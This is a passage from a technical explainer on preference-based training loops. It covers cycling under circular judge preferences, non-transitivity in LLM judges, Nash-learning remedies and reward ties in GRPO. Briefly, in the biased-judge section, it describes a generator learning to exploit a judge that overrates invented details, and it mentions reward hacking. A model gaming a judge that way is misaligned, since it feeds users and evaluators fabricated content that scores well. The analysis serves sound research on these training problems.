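new share of style i = old share × exp(η × w) / Z

Here w is the chance that style i beats an answer from the current generator, η is the step size, and Z rescales the shares so they add up to 1. This update is also the best solution to one round of KL-penalised training in which the score is the win rate against the current generator and the penalty is the distance from that generator, weighted by 1/η.

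Suppose η is 5 and the generator starts with 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 45% and C wins 55%. Relative to A, the update multiplies B's share by exp(−0.25), or 0.78, and C's by exp(0.25), or 1.28. After rescaling, the shares are 49.2%, 19.2% and 31.6%. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Updates | A | B | C | Strongest counter-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
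| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | C wins 55% |
| 1 | 49.2% | 19.2% | 31.6% | C wins 56% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 18.2% | 60.7% | B wins 58% |
| 9 | 14.2% | 75.5% | 10.3% | A wins 63% |
| 14 | 86.9% | 6.6% | 6.5% | C wins 66% |

The lead passes from A to C to B and back to A. After 14 updates, B and C have nearly equal shares, as they did at the start, but A's share has grown from 50% to 87%. Each new generator beats the one before it, with win rates between 50.6% and 53.8%. Yet the last generator ties with the first, and a generator that writes only in style C beats the last more easily than it beats the first.

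The average of the first 14 mixtures in this run, counting the starting one, is 33% A, 38% B and 29% C. No style beats that average more than 52% of the time. Averaging the loop's generators therefore gives a good answer to the judge's circular preferences, even though the latest generator alone does not. Methods that keep an archive of old opponents or aim for a Nash policy make use of this.

The spiral moves outward because of the size of the steps. The product of the three shares is largest when the shares are equal and approaches zero when any style disappears. Each update multiplies this product by exp(η × the sum of the three win rates)/Z³. The win rates always add up to 1.5, so the numerator is exp(1.5η). The current mixture's win rate against itself is 0.5, and because the exponential function curves upward, Z is at least exp(0.5η). Z³ is therefore at least exp(1.5η), so the product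 can never rise. In the example it falls from 0.031 to 0.004.

This process is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and the equal mixture is its equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the update moves players away from such an equilibrium and towards the boundary, where at least one strategy has almost no probability, even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes. Cheung (2018) shows in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that a very small constant step doesn't prevent the problem either. If the step is small enough and the game has a single equilibrium that uses every strategy, the probabilities of at least two strategies repeatedly fall almost to zero and rise again.

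If the steps become infinitely small, the spiral closes into an orbit. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that almost every path in this continuous version returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof relies on a quantity that stays constant along the path. In the three-style example, this quantity is equivalent to the product of the shares. The proof covers a broad family of learning rules, so replacing multiplicative weights with another rule in that family wouldn't stop the rotation.

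Averages behave better in both versions. According to *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, the average strategies in the discrete version come close to equilibrium, and a smaller step size brings them closer. These averages don't help a developer who releases only the latest generator.

Real loops also sample answers instead of working with exact probabilities. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) analyses players who draw one strategy each round and update on the result. Players who start exactly at equilibrium would stay there without sampling, but sampling moves them away from it, and in two-player games they end up spending almost all their time close to a single strategy.

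A training loop could therefore produce long runs of one style. If another style's share falls to 0.01%, only about one in 40 batches of 256 answers will contain an example of it. Until one appears, training can't reinforce that style, and the log looks as if the generator has converged.

### Two learners that chase each other

Cycling can also happen without circular preferences, when the generator and the judge both learn and each reacts to the other. The best-known case is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

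Suppose x measures how much longer the generator's summaries are than human ones, and w is the weight the judge puts on length. The generator tries to increase w × x, its score for length. The judge is learning to mark down whatever sets the generator's summaries apart, so it tries to decrease w × x. With a step size of 0.1, both update at once:

new x = x + 0.1w

new w = w − 0.1x

At the start, the summaries are too long (x = 1) and the judge gives length no weight (w = 0). The judge learns to penalise length, so the generator writes shorter summaries. When they reach the right length, the judge still penalises length heavily, so the generator overshoots. The judge then learns to reward length, and the process reverses. Each step multiplies x² + w² by exactly 1.01, so the pair spirals outward. It completes a turn in about 63 steps and is then 37% farther from the balanced point, x = w =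 0, than when it started.

At any moment, the judge ranks summaries in a consistent order, either from short to long or from long to short. The rotation comes from changes in that order. In Matching Pennies, one of the games that Mertikopoulos and colleagues discuss, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. The players' strategies also rotate around the equilibrium, even though each player has only two options, too few to form a circle of preferences.

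The rotation in this example would spiral inward if the judge's weight also shrank by 5% at every step. The risk of cycling is greatest when the judge's training rewards it for catching the generator. A judge trained only to match people's preferences isn't rewarded for opposing the generator. In Iacob and colleagues' search, the adversarial pool gave the reviewers an incentive to catch the generator, but human verdicts on other papers limited how far the reviewers could move.

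### How often language-model judges produce circles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured circular preferences in the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023. The judges compared 20 models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

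They called three verdicts non-transitive if no ranking could fit them, even a ranking with ties. Three comparisons with three possible outcomes give 27 patterns, of which 14 fit no ranking. Only two of the 14 are full circles. The other 12 include ties, for example when A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie. Xu and colleagues also repeated the count without the tie band, which leaves almost nothing but full circles:

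| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All well separated | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| The two weaker ones close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| The two stronger ones close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, circles were most common when the three models were closely matched. Each row covers only one set of three models, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted every set. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Its verdicts depended so heavily on the order of presentation that averaging them over the two orders often gave a result near 50%. Most of its 21% to 23% therefore reflects inconsistent ties rather than circles.

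Order also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases. With the three closely matched models, all three verdicts stayed the same when the order changed on only 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of the 68 non-transitive cases was among those 217. Circles that don't depend on order, like the one in Condorcet's example, were therefore very rare in this test.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning first raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of circles without the tie band from 23 to 47. A checklist of criteria made little difference. These were ordinary models following a prompt, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

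Circles on single instructions don't necessarily add up to circles between whole models. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no strict circle in any of the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 models. When they used only one randomly chosen order per comparison, at least one circle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. A loop that asks the judge only once per pair to save money could therefore create a circle that using both orders would remove.

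Milder inconsistencies remained even after averaging. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, which beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would predict the same 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual figure was 72%. Such differences affect rankings against a fixed opponent. Of the 20 models, only 20% kept the same rank whichever model served as the opponent.

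Results for later judges are similar. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found intransitive verdicts in 2.2% to 2.6% of sets of three answers for GPT-4o, and in 22% to 23% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also counts some combinations that include ties as intransitive. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of taking its most likely verdict cut the rates to at most 0.7% for GPT-4o and at most 4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

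*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to any circular group when the judge compares seven models' answers to each question. The measure also treats a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a preference in both directions. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which it sees first. That one verdict links all seven into a circular group, so the measure is 100% for that question.

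Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without those that contributed to circular groups. Removing these verdicts, about a fifth of the data, lowered the measure from 64% to 51%, but agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Many of the removed verdicts were probably close calls on which people also disagree.

### Are circles too rare to matter?

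The argument for ignoring circles is that a good judge seldom produces them and that training averages over many prompts. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on one prompt, and the reverse on another, the two circles cancel. Only a circle that runs in the same direction on most prompts can make the generator cycle, and Xu and colleagues found no such circle between whole models.

But successive generators in a loop are usually much more alike than two models from different companies, and GPT-4-Turbo's full circles were about eleven times as common among close models as among well-separated ones. Closeness matters because a large enough difference in quality outweighs the circle. In the three-style example, the circle is worth 0.85 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 70% chance of winning. If C is one point better than B in quality, B's chance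 of beating C falls from 70% to 46% and the circle breaks. Large improvements early in training can therefore hide a circle that appears once the improvements become small.

The loop also searches for whatever beats the current generator, so it is likely to find a circular advantage if one exists, even if none appeared among 20 models built for other purposes.

But closeness also weakens this reply by making ties and order effects more common, and these accounted for nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's circles. In such cases, a loop that averages both orders would mostly get noise, which slows learning but doesn't push the generator in a consistent direction. Circles may also become less common as generators improve. Xu and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), who found that in real-world games, circles were most common among middling players and rarer among the best.

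The low rates are therefore good evidence that accidental circles on single prompts won't cause a loop to cycle. They are weaker evidence about stable circles between styles, because the 20 models weren't chosen to trade one criterion against another, and none of the measurements tracked a generator through training. The risk of cycling is probably highest when a loop has stopped making large gains and its judge combines several criteria, or several people's judgments, by majority vote.

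## Methods that stop cycling

One way to stop cycling is to keep earlier generators and make each new one compete with them as well as with the latest. Another is to train towards a Nash policy, a mixture of outputs that no other policy beats more than half the time under the judge's preferences.

### Remembering past opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of keeping past champions as opponents in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) wrote and modified programs to find one that did best against the champions of the last K rounds. The best program became the new champion, and old champions never changed.

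Kumar and colleagues ran this search from 96 human-written programs. They found 77% fewer circles of three among the champions with K = 10 than with K = 1.

Part of this reduction follows from the training objective. In any circle of three champions, the newest one loses to an older one, so no circles could exist if every champion beat all its predecessors. Some circles remained with K = 10, so some champions must have lost to a predecessor, perhaps because the search scored programs in group battles while the count used one-on-one battles.

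A program that evolves against only one opponent can become narrow. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a different program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved program did so against only 27.9%. When the opponent changed over many rounds, programs got better against human-written opponents they had never met, even with K = 1. A changing opponent can therefore make programs more general without a long memory.

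The judge in these experiments was a simulator whose result defines who won, so a program recorded as beating ten old champions did beat them. When a language model ranks a new summary above ten older ones, the summary may only have a feature that the model overrates. The experiments therefore show that memory reduces cycling in a game with fixed rules, but not what it does when the cycling comes from a judge's errors or when the generator can exploit the judge.

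The method is closely related to fictitious play, which dates from 1951 and makes each new strategy the best reply to the average of all past ones. In the earlier example of three summary styles, terse notes (A) beat dense paragraphs (B), B beats plain narratives (C), and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If fictitious play starts from A and switches styles whenever two replies are equally good, it adds C twice, then B three times, then A three times, and so on. When the archive holds 18 generators, seven write in style A, six in B and five in C. No style beats a random draw from this archive more than 51.1% of the time. But the newest generator still writes in a single style, which another style beats 70% of the time.

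An archive therefore produces a good final generator only if some candidate does well against everything in it. None of the three summary styles does, but some Core War programs do, and one evolved program defeated 80% of the human-written ones.

### Never discarding a test

A loop can also keep old tests instead of old opponents. In *Generative Adversarial Loops* (Oj, Jain and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent searches for inputs on which the current algorithm fails. A second agent then rewrites the algorithm until it passes the new tests and all the earlier ones. A discarded version can't return, because the loop keeps the test it failed.

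Oj and colleagues argue that this process must reach an ideal algorithm. Inputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many, and a benchmark that keeps growing will eventually contain them all. The argument also requires that the second agent succeeds in every round and that some algorithm can pass every test.

The last condition fails when the judge's preferences are circular. Suppose each new summariser must beat all earlier ones. After A and C, no style qualifies, because B loses to A. The loop then stops at C, even though B beats C 70% of the time.

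The number of possible prompts is finite, but it is so large that this also helps little in practice. Oj and colleagues ran two rounds on each of two problems, and their results show that keeping a test makes a regression visible but doesn't always prevent it. For an algorithm that lets a model read longer texts, the score on the first new test rose from 0 to 1.00 and then fell to 0.97 in the second round, while the score on the second test rose from 0.57 to 0.83. For an algorithm that compresses a model's working memory, the average on a standard benchmark rose from 0.750 to 0.768 and then fell to 0.758.

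### The Nash policy

If no single output beats all the others, the loop can aim for a mixture. Munos and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It treats training as a game between two generators that answer the same prompts. The first chooses its policy π to maximise the following quantity, and the second chooses its policy π′ to minimise it:

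P(π beats π′) − β × KL(π, ref) + β × KL(π′, ref)

Here ref is the reference, usually the generator before training, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The second penalty has a plus sign because the second player minimizes the total. The game is symmetric, so both players end up with the same policy.

Without the KL terms, the three-style game is easy to solve. If a, b and c are the shares of the styles in the mixture, their win rates against it are:

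A: 0.5 + 0.2(b − c)

B: 0.5 + 0.2(c − a)

C: 0.5 + 0.2(a − b)

No style beats a Nash policy more than half the time, so b can't exceed c, c can't exceed a, and a can't exceed b. The three shares must therefore be equal, and the policy writes in each style a third of the time.

With the KL terms, each output's probability at equilibrium is its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(w/β) and rescaled, where w is its win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. If the reference writes 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, the equilibrium depends on β:

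| β | A | B | C | Strongest counter-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 23.9% | 26.3% | C wins 55.2% |
| 0.1 | 40.3% | 23.7% | 36.0% | C wins 53.3% |
| 0.01 | 33.4% | 32.1% | 34.4% | C wins 50.3% |

A strong penalty keeps the generator close to the reference, where another style can still beat it, while a weak penalty brings the generator close to the equal mixture.

### Why the last round has to be good

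Training may not reach an equilibrium even when it is known. Many methods for preference games, like multiplicative weights, guarantee only that the average of their rounds comes close to it.

To use that average, a developer would have to store the generator from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so a thousand rounds would fill 16 terabytes. Averaging the parameters isn't a substitute, because it doesn't average the outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for methods in which the generator itself converges.

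Nash-MD, the method from Munos and colleagues, has this property. Its opponent is a blend of the current generator and the reference, which multiplies powers of their probabilities. After T updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium with KL terms is at most proportional to 1/T. But *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that sampling exactly from such a blend is difficult in practice.

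### Extragradient preference optimisation, step by step

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, make the last round converge by trying out each update before applying it. One update has three steps:

1. **Trial step.** Measure each output's win rate w against the current generator, and compute a trial generator:

   trial share = old share^(1 − ηβ) × reference share^(ηβ) × exp(ηw) / Z

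As before, η is the step size and Z makes the shares add up to 1. The method next measures each output's win rate against the trial generator. For the real step, it goes back to the old shares and applies the same formula with the new win rates, then discards the trial generator.

Suppose η is 5, β is 0.01, and the generator starts at the reference mixture of 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. The trial generator has 49.2% A, 19.2% B and 31.6% C, exactly what one multiplicative-weights update gives. Because it contains more C, which beats A, the win rate of A falls from 50% to 47.5% in the second measurement. The real step therefore cuts A to 44.7%, before C has actually become common. Further updates give:

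| Updates | A | B | C | Strongest counter-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | C wins 55.0% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 21.2% | 34.1% | C wins 54.7% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 32.2% | 40.9% | B wins 52.8% |
| 9 | 36.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% | C wins 51.1% |
| 14 | 32.5% | 33.1% | 34.5% | B wins 50.4% |

The generator still circles the equilibrium but now spirals inward. After 14 multiplicative-weights updates with the same step size, C beat the generator 66% of the time. With the pull towards the reference but no trial step, C would still win 62% of the time, so the pull explains little of the improvement.

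Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, each update multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. Noise in the win rates doesn't slow this down, but it leaves an error proportional to the noise variance divided by β. To get within ε of the equilibrium of the game without KL terms, a developer can set β in proportion to ε, and the number of updates then grows roughly as 1/ε.

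The proof requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible outputs. For three styles the limit is about 0.14, but the example above converges with a much larger step. For a language model, n is so large that the permitted step is practically zero, so the theorem doesn't cover actual training runs, although it explains why the method works.

In practice, Zhou and colleagues train on pairs of outputs with a version of the IPO loss. In theory, the pairs should be drawn uniformly from all possible outputs, but most of those would be gibberish, so they sample varied outputs from the current generator instead. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts from a safety dataset, and another model of the same type acted as the judge. The two best EGPO checkpoints beat the reference in 76.9% and 77.4% of comparisons, compared with about 73% for Nash-MD.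 They also beat Nash-MD directly in 53% to 56% of comparisons. The judge used in training also did the evaluation, so these win rates are proxy scores, not gold scores.

### Proximal-point and magnetic methods

The trial generator is only an estimate of the next generator. A proximal-point method computes win rates against the actual next generator, so it has to solve a small game in every round. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), this game has two KL penalties, one for distance from the fixed reference and one for distance from the previous round's generator. The second penalty makes each small game easier to solve than the original, so ordinary self-play, in which the generator competes with its current version, can find an approximate solution.

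Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the last round converges to the equilibrium with the original KL terms, up to an error that depends on how accurately the method solves each small game. For self-play on its own, they could prove convergence only when the KL penalty was strong enough. In simulations with weak penalties, self-play progressed irregularly.

Tiapkin and colleagues' practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous round's generator with a moving average of the generator's past parameters. They used it to train a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and a separate judge with 27 billion parameters evaluated the results. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with online IPO, which is equivalent to plain self-play, and 53.4% with online DPO. Online IPO lost narrowly to online DPO, although DPO assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and so can't represent cyclic ones. Treating preferences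 as a game therefore helped in this test only once the updates were stable. They left out EGPO and Nash-MD because they estimated that each configuration would take about a thousand GPU-hours.

Magnetic methods instead target the equilibrium without KL terms. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) also penalise distance from a reference, which they call the magnet, but periodically replace it with the current generator. In the three-style example with β = 0.1, the first stage ends at 40% A, 24% B and 36% C, and C wins 53.3% against that mixture. With this mixture as the new magnet, the next stage ends at 32% A, 28% B and 40% C, and the strongest counter-style wins only 51.5%. Further stages approach the equal mixture. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to the equilibrium without KL terms, but don't say how many stages it takes. They replace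 the magnet after a fixed number of updates because it is hard to tell when a stage has converged.

Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts for three rounds. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 51.8% of cases after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play produced only 30.1% wins and 54.2% ties. Keeping the magnet fixed also gave worse results. They chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, which also makes cycling unlikely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that updating the opponent and the magnet improves results, but weak evidence that it stops cycling.

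In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, EGPO narrowly beat the magnetic method, winning between 50.6% and 53.1% of their direct comparisons. The magnetic method beat Nash-MD directly, despite doing slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. The results among these last three fit a single ranking, with the magnetic method first, Nash-MD second and the reference third, so they don't form a cycle, although Zhou and colleagues call them non-transitive. They do contradict the Bradley–Terry model, under which the method with the higher win rate against the reference would also win the direct comparison.

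Cycling can also be stopped without KL terms. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which uses the previous round's win rates to anticipate the next ones. It needs only one new measurement per update, and its last round converges to the original equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every possible output a positive probability. Almost no real writing task meets this condition, because an output that loses to all the others has zero probability in any equilibrium. They tested the method on artificial games with 10 and 100 options, but lacked the computing resources to test it on language models.

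### A mixture that nobody wanted

A Nash policy may not give anyone what they want. Suppose that in Condorcet's example 40% of readers put brevity first (A, B, C), 35% coverage (B, C, A) and 25% ease of reading (C, A, B). If the judge is a randomly chosen reader, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Nash policy then produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The coverage group is larger than the ease-of-reading group, yet its favourite style, B, appears less often than C. Each reader also gets a style at random, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) objects that such randomness can be undesirable where consistency matters.

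The usual defence of randomising is that, whatever fixed choice is made, a majority would prefer some alternative. If the generator always wrote terse notes, 60% of readers would rather have a narrative. When one output beats all the others, the Nash policy always chooses it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) also shows that the Nash policy uses only outputs from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every output outside it. This addresses the worry about poor outputs, but not the complaint of a reader who wants the same style every time.

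Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a leader writes an answer, and a follower reads it and writes one that the judge is likely to prefer. Without KL terms, the leader has no reason to randomise and can choose the answer with the best worst case. Among these readers that is A, which wins at least 40% of them against either alternative, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. The follower answers A with C, and C with B, so a reader who asks for two revisions sees all three styles. In their experiments with language models, the leader did about as well as a Nash policy, and the follower's revisions did better than RLHF or Nash training. The approach suits a system whose users can ask for another draft, but it helps less when the first answer is final.

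### Biased judges and the choice of KL penalty

A Nash policy also inherits the judge's biases. Tiapkin and colleagues list reinforcing annotators' biases as a risk of their method. Suppose the judge overrates summaries with vivid invented details and prefers them to each of the three ordinary styles 60% of the time. Without KL terms, the Nash policy would write only these summaries. It would still meet its guarantee, because no other policy beats it under this judge's preferences.

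The KL terms limit the damage, but only weakly when β is small. If 1% of the reference's summaries contain invented details and the rest are divided equally among the ordinary styles, the equilibrium multiplies the odds of an invented detail by exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.1, the share of such summaries rises only to 2.7%, but at β = 0.01 it reaches 99.6%. A small β brings the generator closer to the original equilibrium, which in this case reflects the judge's error.

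The KL terms change which equilibrium the loop reaches, and this is the usual objection to them. The change is a drawback if the judge is accurate, but a safeguard if it is not. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, a paper on training image generators, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effects of two kinds of penalty. A penalty for moving away from the previous generator keeps the updates stable, and one for moving away from the original generator limits reward hacking.

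Moving the reference gives up the second protection. At β = 0.1, each completed stage multiplies the odds of an invented detail by 2.7, so the share of outputs with one reaches 99.6% after ten stages, the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.01. A moving reference makes sense only with a judge that has agreed well with gold scores on the generator's recent outputs. With a less reliable judge, a fixed reference and a moderate β are safer, and they can still keep the circle's effect small. In the three-style example with β = 0.1, the strongest counter-style won only 53.3% of the time.

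## Ties when a group of candidates gets the same reward

When every candidate in a group gets the same reward, the loop learns nothing from its judge, whereas a loop that drifts or cycles still learns something, even if it is the wrong thing. GRPO is especially prone to ties because it compares each candidate only with others for the same prompt.

### How a tie cancels the update

The adjusted score that GRPO gives each candidate is called its advantage, and it determines how far the update raises or lowers that candidate's probability:

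advantage = (candidate's reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight solutions to a mathematics problem earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If only one is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Some programs add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero, as in *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Others set the advantage to zero directly, as in *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Either way, the rewards have no effect on the update.

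When seven of the eight solutions are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, as large in magnitude as the advantage a lone correct solution gets. When all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, so the signal disappears abruptly instead of fading as the generator improves.

Standard GRPO also has a KL penalty, which doesn't depend on the rewards. In a tied group, it is the only term that still affects the generator, and it pulls the generator back towards the reference model. Some developers leave the penalty out, and then a tied group contributes nothing to the update.

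### How often groups tie

If each of the G candidates in a group passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a tie is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all G candidates pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail.

| Pass rate | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
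| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Ties are as common at pass rates of 10% and 1% as at 90% and 99%. As a model's pass rate approaches 100%, more groups tie, so it loses the training signal that helped it improve. Larger groups tie less often, but generating eight times as many candidates takes about eight times as much compute, and more than half the groups still tie at a 99% pass rate.

A moderate average pass rate can hide many ties. If the generator passes half the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, its average is 74.5%. Groups of eight would tie 9.5% of the time if every prompt had that pass rate, but with this split they tie 47% of the time.

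Yu and colleagues measured ties in the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight responses. Rewards tied in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%). The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. The tied steps used more than 46 million tokens, or about 580 per response if each step handled one prompt. That is a plausible response length, so the percentages probably describe individual groups rather than whole batches. They don't separate groups that were all correct from groups that were all wrong.

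Ties can be common before training starts. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) drew 16 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base to each of 256 mathematics problems, and 92 of the 256 groups tied. Groups with only correct answers become more common as training succeeds. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), their share levels off below 100% because the generator still solves some problems only some of the time.

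### Which ties do harm

A tie is harmless if the generator has mastered the task and the check is sound, because there is nothing left to learn from that prompt. The loss is mainly computing time, but the batch also becomes less informative. If 59% of its groups tie, the average update from the rest has about 56% more random error than if every group had counted.

An all-wrong group is worse than an all-correct one because the generator gets no guidance on the prompts where it most needs to improve. At a pass rate of 1%, only about one in 13 groups of eight contains a success. An all-correct group can also hide faulty reasoning if the check is too coarse to catch it.

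The most harmful ties occur when the reward measures agreement rather than correctness. The generator can then give the same wrong answer every time and receive full reward. Remedies for ordinary ties don't help in this case, because they assume the reward is right whenever it differs between candidates.

### Discarding tied groups

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*. It discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes to a GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first four raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, from 30 to 42 points, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50. The paper tested the changes in only one order, so part of that last gain may depend on the other four.

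At the tie rate in Yu and Li's logs, a loop would have to sample 2.4 groups for each one it kept. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the run needed fewer updates and a few very long responses took up most of the generation time anyway. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that published results usually give the number of updates, while the number of sampling steps can be about five times as high. It also calculates that getting both a success and a failure from a prompt with pass rate p takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples on average, which is 3 samples at a pass rate of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

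*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling drops most of the very hard and very easy prompts and so concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It proposes drawing more candidates for hard prompts instead. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *COPO* that this waste is worst for small models, which fail most prompts completely.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes another imbalance. On a prompt with a 10% pass rate, a wrong answer's group of eight ties if the other seven are wrong too, which happens 48% of the time. Discarding these groups nearly doubles the average penalty for wrong answers, because it removes many zeros from the average. The average credit for correct answers barely changes, because their groups hardly ever tie. The paper concludes that the generator learns to avoid its observed errors more than to repeat its rare successes. But the advantages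 in each group still add up to zero, so the imbalance is in the average per answer, and total penalties don't outweigh total credit.

In a small test with groups of eight responses, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required more computation and limited accuracy after about 75 steps. The paper suggests that filtering can leave only inferior responses to compare, but that explanation doesn't fit *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or drops whole groups.

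### Adding failures to all-correct groups

Another approach keeps the tied group and adds something that makes its rewards differ. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested several ways to do this on 4,300 MATH problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. In the main method, the generator writes two deliberately wrong solutions, which are grouped with six correct ones. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

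For comparison, they added imaginary rewards of zero to the calculation without writing any wrong solutions. This gives every correct solution the same positive advantage. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Treatment | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Wrong solutions written by the generator | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Correct solutions with only the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
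| Two imaginary zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three imaginary zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Extra score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |

Larger advantages did not reliably give better results. With the 4-billion-parameter model, going from one imaginary zero reward to eight raised the advantage of a correct solution from 0.33 to 0.97, but the average score fell from 36.6 to 32.4. That model did worse with every number of zeros tested than with ordinary GRPO. Adding zeros reinforces all correct solutions equally, so it gives no information about which reasoning to prefer.

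Changing only the final answer hurt both models, probably because the update then penalised sound reasoning along with the false answer. A whole wrong solution gives the generator actual errors to avoid, but it may not make those errors unprompted, and writing them takes extra computing time. Llama-3.1-8B also gained much less, rising from 25.0 to 25.6. On mixtures of tied and untied prompts, the method still gained 1.8 to 3.1 points.

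### Rescuing all-wrong groups

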